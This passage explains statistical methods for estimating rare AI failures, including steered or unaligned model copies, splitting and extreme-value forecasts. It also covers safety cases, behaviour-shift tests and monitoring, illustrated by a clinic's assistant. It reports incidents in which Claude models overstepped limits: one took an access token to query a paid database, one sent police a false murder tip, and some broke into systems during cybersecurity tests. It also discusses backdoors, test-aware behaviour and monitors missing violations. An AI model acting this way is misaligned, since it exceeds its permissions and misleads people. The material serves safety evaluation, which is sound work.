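In 1,000 replies, the engineers will probably get about 500 doses in milligrams and no mention of tablets. Their estimate would then be 2 in a million, one-fifth of the true value. The calculated error would be only about 3%, because all the weights they observe are equal.

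About once in 1,000 such tests, a reply mentions tablets. Its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.8%, or 800 times the true value. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is still unbiased, but engineers who run the test only once will probably underestimate the failure rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the probability that the copy commits a violation, the variance of the estimate is

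(μ² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + χ² / r].

The first term is large when the copy rarely commits violations. In the second term, χ² measures how much the copy's mix of violations differs from the original's. In the example, χ² is zero for the first copy and about 320,000 for the second. The estimate from the second copy has a true typical error of about 25 times the quantity being estimated.

Engineers can't reliably detect this problem from the sample, because the replies that contribute most to χ² are the ones the copy almost never produces. Yang and colleagues point out that the measurement is least reliable where the copy's coverage is worst. Repeating the test with the same copy doesn't help much, because most repetitions will give the same wrong answer.

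A low estimate is therefore not an upper limit on the violation rate, but a high estimate can show that the rate is too high. Weights cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. If engineers draw patients' questions at random and obtain an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for doses, the true rate is probably at least 5 in a million. The assistant fails because this is above the clinic's limit of 3.3 in a million.

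To get an upper limit, the engineers also need replies from the unaltered model. If they sample 10,000 and none fails, the zero-failure bound of 3 in 10,000 covers any ways of failing that the copy misses. The importance-sampling estimate can't lower that bound.

### Training the copy

Yang and colleagues try to find more routes by training the copy's weights, which gives them more freedom than steering. Their method needs no examples of the violation. It trains the copy to raise a substitute score, which engineers can calculate for any reply, and penalises it for concentrating on a few easy routes.

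The substitute score can be broader than the violation. If the concern is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the score might reward only the delete command. The copy will waste some trials on deletions that fail for lack of permission, and these count as zero. A score that is too narrow does more harm, because the copy may miss whole groups of violations, and the penalty cannot restore them.

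They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion. The tests covered more than 300 rare events whose probabilities had been estimated independently. For the most easily verified events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation needed to train the copy.

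The estimates were still rough. With 128 GPT-2 replies per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The clinic can use such an estimate to tell whether a rate is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but not whether it is just above or below the tolerated limit.

### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

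Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe copy of the model, but they don't calculate weights. They blend the two models' scores for each token, using a setting α that ranges from 0 (only the copy) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, starting where compliance is common, and extrapolate the trend to the original.

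In their tests, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7. It falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is one in a million.

They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that had produced no compliance in 100 replies. The task was to separate requests with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. Their method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This saving applies to ranking requests, not to estimating their failure rates accurately.

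The method also did better than importance sampling, though Pernice and Aranguri's version of importance sampling drew every reply from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned the strength of the steering. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. The line would not account for a safeguard in the original model that switches on near α = 1, or for a route to failure that exists only in the original.

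### Splitting

Splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If every violation has to pass through stages A₁, A₂ and so on up to the violation itself, Aₖ, its probability is

μ = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × … × Pr(Aₖ | Aₖ₋₁).

If an event requires six steps in sequence, and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous steps have occurred, the event has a probability of one in a million. To estimate that probability, engineers might run 1,000 trials and keep the 100 or so that complete the first step. They then start 1,000 new trials from copies of those, keep the ones that complete the second step, and continue through the sixth. After these 6,000 partial trials, the estimate is typically off by about 23% if the trials within each step are independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million trials for the same precision.

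The real saving is smaller, because trials that start from copies of the same trial tend to be alike. *SCARCE* notes another drawback. When a program chooses each stage's threshold from the same samples it uses to estimate the probabilities, the estimate depends on the path the program happened to take.

For the clinic, the stages of a leak might be opening a patient's record, starting an email to an outside address and putting text from the record in the email. The formula requires every leak to pass through every stage. If a receptionist pastes part of a record into the chat, the assistant can leak it without opening the record, and the estimate will leave out such leaks.

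Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this requirement. Their program uses the unaltered model to write many replies in parallel, and pauses at intervals to group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It copies replies in small groups that seem more likely to do so and drops some from large groups that seem less likely. Each reply has a weight, and copying or dropping replies leaves a group's total weight unchanged.

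For example, suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two seem likely to give a dose. Those two have a total weight of 0.02. The program replaces them with 50 copies that weigh 0.0004 each, and reduces the other 98 replies to 50 that weigh 0.0196 each. If five of the 50 copies go on to give a dose and none of the other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. They use the model's internal activations to guide the grouping, which requires no extra training. Because all the text comes from the original model, engineers can also change the definition of a violation later and reuse the same replies. Replies from a copy steered towards the old definition may not cover the new one.

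This method can still miss a route to a violation. If the route begins with a token that has a one in a million chance of appearing, that token is unlikely to turn up among a few hundred partial replies, so the program will probably have no reply containing it to copy.

A related method needs no access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) repeatedly narrows its sample to more severe cases of behaviours such as excessive length or endless repetition. In four set-ups, the method's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. As with the steered copies, this agreement confirms the method only at rates that plain sampling can also measure.

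### Random inputs and internal activations

Work on this problem for language models began with Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often a random input would make a model output a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came only from the input.

The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, in which each token was drawn independently. To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and distribution. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events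 even once.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raised the target's score. The other altered whole inputs one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that raised the score only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

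The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations and estimates how much of it lies in the region that produces the target token. The more successful version splits each input's activations into two parts and assumes the parts are independent, so it can pair any first part with any second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

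Importance sampling gave the best results. The method that recombines activations was second best, and the simpler extrapolation was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an example of the failure. They illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code derived from the input. Searching for an input that gives one particular code would be hopeless, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Searching could be just as hopeless for a model that misbehaves only after a secret password. They also suggest applying such methods to a very broad distribution of inputs, to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

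These experiments differ greatly from the clinic's problem. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a filter could easily block a single forbidden token and that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### The cost of an underestimate

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same small models and found that the best method depends on how serious an underestimate is.

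Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p / q − ln(p / q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that engineers testing a real system don't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own score stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalises underestimates than overestimates.

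They also introduced a method that applies splitting to the activations. It fits a distribution to typical activations and moves in stages towards the region that produces the target token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it outperformed all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

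The clinic might prefer a method that tends to overestimate its leak rate, since an underestimate would be worse, but such a method can still underestimate. Recombining activations gives a valid answer only if the two parts are independent. If they are dependent in a way that makes failures more common, the estimate could be too low. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds either. Their method may find activations that no text produces, and the distribution it fits may be wrong in the extreme region that matters.

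Even the reference values are uncertain at these rates. For a token with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four examples, so the reference has a typical error of about 48%.

### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

A clinic that tests an AI system on 1,000 questions may also want to know how bad the worst answer to the next 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations such as record floods.

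They start with the probability p that a reply to a given question contains the violation. This can vary between questions even if no test reply contains one. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for the riskiest questions,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The engineers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n questions, the riskiest one should have a score that about one question in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1 / n gives

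ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and therefore p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that, among 1,000 test questions, the cutoff for the riskiest 1% is a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest single question has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Between those two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 questions is then 10 to the power −2.67, or about 1 in 460. For 100,000 questions it is about 1 in 60. Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 test questions would almost certainly have produced no failures.

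Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the extreme-value method on questions about making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

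They also forecast the chance of at least one violation when every question gets one reply,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is closer to what the clinic wants to know. From 1,000 test questions, forecasts for deployments of up to 500,000 had an average error of about a factor of 20. This chance can be high even when no single question is especially risky, because many small risks add up.

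The forecasts assume that questions in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of that distribution where the straight line holds. Neither assumption is safe if patients' questions change or an attacker adapts. The line also depends on only ten scores, so a slightly different sample of questions can change the forecast considerably.

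In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which understates the risk because it leaves out paraphrases. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as an alternative that would take less compute than drawing many replies. Angell and colleagues implemented it, and their estimates cover any reply that the judge classifies as harmful.

Angell and colleagues used these estimates to predict the chance that at least one of n new questions would have a risk above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of test questions at or below the threshold, this chance is

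1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than the clinic's problem. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to make predictions about the other 70%, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. They also used the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail. If no test question exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many questions follow. Predicting risks higher than any in the test requires an assumption about the tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues make.

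### Access, coverage and guarantees

None of the methods in the table gives an upper limit on a violation rate. The fourth column shows the lowest rates at which the researchers could compare their results with an independent reference.

| Method | Access needed | What varies | Lowest rates checked | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Activations and token probabilities | Replies to one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Unbiased estimate |
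| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Replies to one prompt | 1 in a billion | Unbiased estimate |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from the model and a less safe copy | Replies to one prompt | About 1 in 100,000 | Extrapolation along a straight line |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Prompts and replies only | Replies | Rates that plain sampling can measure | Estimate |
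| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Model gradients and a known input distribution | Inputs | 1 in a billion | Estimate, often zero for the rarest events |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Activations | Inputs | 1 in a billion | Estimate that assumes independence |
| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations | Inputs | 1 in a billion | Estimate that assumes a fitted distribution |
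| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Prompts and replies | Deployments up to about 1,000 times the test's size | Forecast that assumes a tail shape |

If a clinic rents its model from a provider, its access may determine which methods it can use. The clinic usually can't steer or retrain the model, and it may not receive the token probabilities either. The provider could run the tests instead, but it would need the clinic's standing instructions and a sample of its patients' questions.

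### Agents and reasoning models

There is little evidence on how well these methods work for agents or for models that reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to both, but a lack of computing power limited their tests to single replies from models without separate reasoning. Yang and colleagues developed their method with agents in mind but tested it on ordinary text from two small models. Pernice and Aranguri argue that their method works with any pass-or-fail test, including tests of conversations with several turns, but their experiments used single harmful requests.

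Jones and colleagues came closest to testing actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned option were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. They note that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

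In theory, importance sampling is simple to extend to reasoning. The weight becomes the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reasoning and the answer together, and the judge checks only the answer. For an agent, the engineers multiply the ratios for everything the model writes during the session. They can ignore the probabilities of the tools' responses, which are the same for both models and cancel out.

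Long outputs can make the weights too uneven to use, even when the copy differs only slightly from the original model at each step. If every token in a reply is 1% more probable under the original model than under the copy, the weight is 1.2 after 20 tokens and about 440 million after 2,000. An agent's session can easily be longer than that. Switching to the original model early keeps the weights small, but it helps only if the first few tokens largely determine whether a violation occurs. In a long session, the decisive step may come an hour after the switch.

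Splitting avoids these weights because it can use the unaltered model throughout, but it has to restart an agent from the middle of a session. The clinic's engineers would need to save the mailbox, the database and any running scripts along with the conversation, and restore all of them for every copy. They can do this in a simulated clinic, but the estimate would then depend on how well the simulation matches the real clinic.

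## Combining the evidence and keeping it valid after release

Each method described so far supports only part of a claim. A proof may cover one program, and a set of clean sessions covers only the population it came from. To decide whether to release its assistant, the clinic has to combine this evidence into what engineers call a safety case, a written argument that a colleague can check and dispute.

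### The structure of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular version of a system in a particular setting. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and give evidence for each. They also state their assumptions and the findings that would overturn the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters.

If the smaller claims leave a gap, more evidence for them does not close it. Suppose the clinic's engineers divide "no record leaves by email" into one claim about the body of each email and another about attachments. Both could be true while the assistant puts a diagnosis in the subject line.

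| | Commands | Patient records | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The machine starts no process outside the approved list | At most one record a year leaves for an outside address | At most 3.3 sessions in a million tell a patient a dose |
| Main evidence | A proof about the program that checks commands | Information-flow rules and a fixed template for outside mail | Clean sessions based on patients' real questions |
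| Supporting evidence | Dry runs of an unlisted command on every known path | Canaries, and attacks on a copy that holds only invented patients | Measurements of the detector's sensitivity |
| Main assumption | Every request to start a process goes through the program | The labels are correct and the rules cover every outgoing channel | The test sessions match real use |
| Defeater | The operating system logs an unlisted process | A canary appears outside the clinic | Staff confirm more doses than the limit can explain |

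### Anthropic's case about sabotage

Anthropic made a case of this kind in a 2025 pilot risk report. It argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The claim did not cover milder faults, such as flattering users, or catastrophes in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

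Much of the evidence came from the models' behaviour. An automated auditor tested the models, starting from written instructions, and a judge assessed the transcripts. Apollo Research contributed an outside evaluation. Anthropic ran a small test for bias in favour of AI in news, and used classifiers to search the models' reasoning for deception and harm.

Anthropic acknowledges that its case is less reassuring about one-off actions. An audit will probably reveal a model that pursues a harmful aim in many conversations, but it may never create the conditions for a single rare act.

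The objection that Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied heavily on behavioural tests applies here too.

Another objection is that a developer may not notice harm quickly. The earliest break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 happened in April, and in August it found one from January. These don't refute the 2025 claim, because they involved later models, but they are a reason to doubt any safety case that assumes the developer would soon discover a harmful action.

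A reassuring claim can also cover less than it seems to. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that the behaviour in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some from everyday work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts one in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping with a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. They are compatible with the September claim, but they show that Claude also works around restrictions outside hacking exercises.

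Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale if the engineers who built the assistant also write its safety case, so someone else should look for defeaters.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose the assistant states a dose in one session in 1,000, and a filter on its replies misses one dose in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a patient receives a dose in

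1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of sessions, which is below the clinic's limit of 3.3 in a million.

Now suppose that one further session in 10,000 has a feature that defeats both barriers, such as a language that neither handles well. The rate becomes about

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101/1,000,000.

The shared cause accounts for 99% of this total. At 10,000 sessions a day, the clinic should expect about one dose a day instead of one every 100 days.

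Testing each barrier separately would hardly reveal the problem. The shared cause raises the assistant's own failure rate only from 10 to 11 in 10,000, and a test of the filter with doses planted in English would miss it completely. The engineers should instead use the general rule

Pr(both fail) = Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails, given that the first has failed).

This means testing the filter on doses the assistant actually stated. In the example, the filter would miss about one in 11 of these, not one in 1,000. The engineers could collect 50 such doses from about 45,000 sessions, and there is a 99% chance that the filter would miss at least one of them.

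An assistant and a filter often share weaknesses because both are language models trained on similar text. One wrong setting can also switch off both. Adding a third model with the same weakness would reduce the chance of all three failing independently to one in a billion, but the one in 10,000 chance of a shared failure would remain.

Barriers that work in different ways share fewer causes of failure. The clinic's template for outside mail works equally well whatever language a patient uses, because the program that fills it in never uses the model's text.

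### A decision for each prohibition

The clinic can let the assistant run report commands. The proof gives no failure rate, but the engineers may have overlooked a path around the checker. Suppose they judge the probability of such a path to be 1%. If one exists, every request for an unlisted command might succeed. To keep the average violation rate below the tolerated 2.7 in 10 million, the assistant must make such requests in fewer than

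0.00000027 / 0.01 = 0.000027

of sessions, or 2.7 in 100,000. About 109,000 sessions without any such request would support that at 95% confidence, a hundredth of the number needed without the proof. The 1% is only a judgement, however, and an attacker could make these requests far more common. Searching for overlooked paths is therefore a better use of the engineers' time than running more sessions.

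The clinic can also let the assistant read records and write to staff, provided all outside mail goes through the template. The information-flow rules are the main protection, and the canaries help reveal false assumptions behind them. The rules will block many tasks that combine strangers' emails with patients' records, so staff will have to approve or finish these. This permission does not cover channels without a flow rule, such as calendar invitations.

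For doses, the evidence is only statistical as long as the assistant writes freely. Suppose the engineers run 1.5 million simulated sessions, staff confirm no doses, and the detector catches at least 75% of them. The upper limit on the rate is

2.996 / (0.75 × 1,500,000) ≈ 2.7 in a million.

This narrowly meets the target of 3.3 in a million. If some kind of session is 25% more common in real use than in the simulation, the limit could rise above the target.

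The clinic should not send patients free-text replies on this evidence. It can start by sending only messages from the pharmacist-approved list, while a free-text version drafts replies to the same patients that are not sent. At 10,000 sessions a day, the clinic would need about four months to collect the 1.2 million clean sessions its target requires. Staff would also have to read the false alarms, about 600 a day at the 6% rate used earlier. These sessions would not show how a conversation develops after a free-text reply, so the clinic should send its first free-text replies to only a small group of patients.

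### Changes that void the evidence

The model's provider may release a new version before those four months are over. If the clinic adopts it, the count of clean sessions for doses restarts at zero, but the proof about commands still holds.

| Change | Commands | Records | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model or new standing instructions | The proof holds | The flow rules hold | The count restarts |
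| A new tool, such as a calendar | Engineers check whether it can start a process | They add labels and rules before switching it on | The count restarts |
| A new or edited report script | Engineers check what else it can start | They check its network access | No effect, unless its output reaches patients |
| A new branch or language | No effect | No effect, if the new mail and files have correct labels | The limit covers only the earlier kinds of session |
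| A new judge model as detector | No effect | No effect on the flow rules | Engineers measure its sensitivity and grade stored sessions again |
| Training the model on patients' letters | The proof holds | The rules do not track what the model has memorised, so engineers test for that | The count restarts |

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its October report. Regular reviews help, but a model can change the day after one, so the clinic should also review its safety case whenever a change listed in the table occurs. It should ask its provider for a fixed version of the model and record the version number in every session's log.

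### Testing whether a model's behaviour has changed

A provider may still change a model without telling its customers. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a statistical test for such changes. A tester needs only the ability to send prompts and a program that scores the replies. The test has four steps:

1. The old and current models answer the same prompt.
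2. The program gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. Call the old model's score b and the current model's score b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. If ε is zero and the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so the money does not grow on average. As in the betting method described earlier, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, the point at which the tester reports a change.

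If the models differ, the network learns which scores are more typical of the old one, and the money tends to grow. For example, if φ(b) is 0.1 and φ(b′) is −0.1, the money grows by 20%. It would reach 20 units after 17 such prompts in a row.

To allow for some change, Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

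Researchers tried the test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training, saved ten altered versions, and compared these with the original on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

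They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose each time. The largest increase came from a group that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes. That version was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every run. So if the clinic trains its assistant to write better letters, it should not assume that the assistant's answers about medicines will stay the same.

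The guarantee with a tolerance depends on a good estimate of the distance. For one version, 3 of 24 runs gave false alarms at two of the tolerance settings. This may be chance, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give at least three false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

The test works best for behaviour common enough to shift the distribution of scores. Suppose a new version of the assistant states a dose in one session in 10,000, a rate about 30 times the clinic's limit. A sample of 2,000 sessions would have only an 18% chance of containing a dose. Richter and colleagues also caution that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The clinic could instead track how often the assistant refuses, opens a record or refers a patient to a pharmacist. A change in any of these rates would be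 a reason to repeat the tests for doses.

Before release, the assistant passes only if the engineers have strong evidence that its violation rate is low. When testing for changes after release, the tester assumes that nothing has changed until the evidence shows otherwise, so a result of "no change detected" may mean only that the tester used too few prompts.

The clinic should continue one test instead of starting a new one each month. Twelve separate tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. A single continuing test keeps the chance at 5% however long it runs. The engineers will need the old model's replies for comparison, so they should generate and store plenty of them before the provider withdraws that model.

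### A false police tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a police tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of a suspect.

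Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

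The lack of an alarm during those 72 days was no evidence that the model hadn't contacted the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules could easily have missed the tip.

The spam filter prevented further harm, but it also made the tip less likely to attract attention. A mail gateway that silently discards forbidden emails could hide a fault in the clinic's assistant in the same way, which is another reason to count blocked attempts.

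Searching old logs can miss violations too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omitted transcripts only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

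Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is much stronger than that of the earlier search, but finding four out of four known cases shows only that the sensitivity is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes that the four are typical of what the search might miss, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

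The clinic can calculate how long a leak might continue without an alarm. Suppose the assistant leaks one randomly chosen record a day, and the database contains 300 canaries and 50,000 real patients. The first canary would leak after an average of 168 days. There is a 65% chance that no canary would leak in the first 72 days, in which case the assistant would have leaked the records of 72 real patients.

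### Monitoring and stopping rules

A monitor that checks actions before they take effect can prevent harm as well as record it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also built tools after the October cases, and that these tools blocked all of those cases in tests. The engineers already knew the cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would block a new kind of action.

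An alarm is most useful if people have decided beforehand how to respond to it. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. In October it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such behaviour. Setting a condition for restarting makes it harder to resume just because time has passed.

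For commands and records, the clinic can stop after a single confirmed violation. An unlisted process means something is wrong with the checker or the assumptions behind its proof, so the engineers should switch off the command tool at once. If a canary is found outside the clinic, they should likewise stop outgoing mail until they find the cause.

A single dose is harder to interpret, because the clinic's limit allows an average of one a month. If the clinic later sends free-text replies to all its patients, it could stop the replies after four confirmed doses in a calendar month. With doses at the tolerated rate and a perfect detector, this rule would stop the replies in about 1.9% of months, which means at least once in roughly one year in five. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the rule would stop the replies within a month 99% of the time, or 94% of the time if the detector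 caught only 75% of doses.

Staff should contact the patient after every confirmed dose, whatever the monthly count. If the engineers change the assistant's instructions after a stop, the approved messages should replace free text until the new version has passed its own tests.
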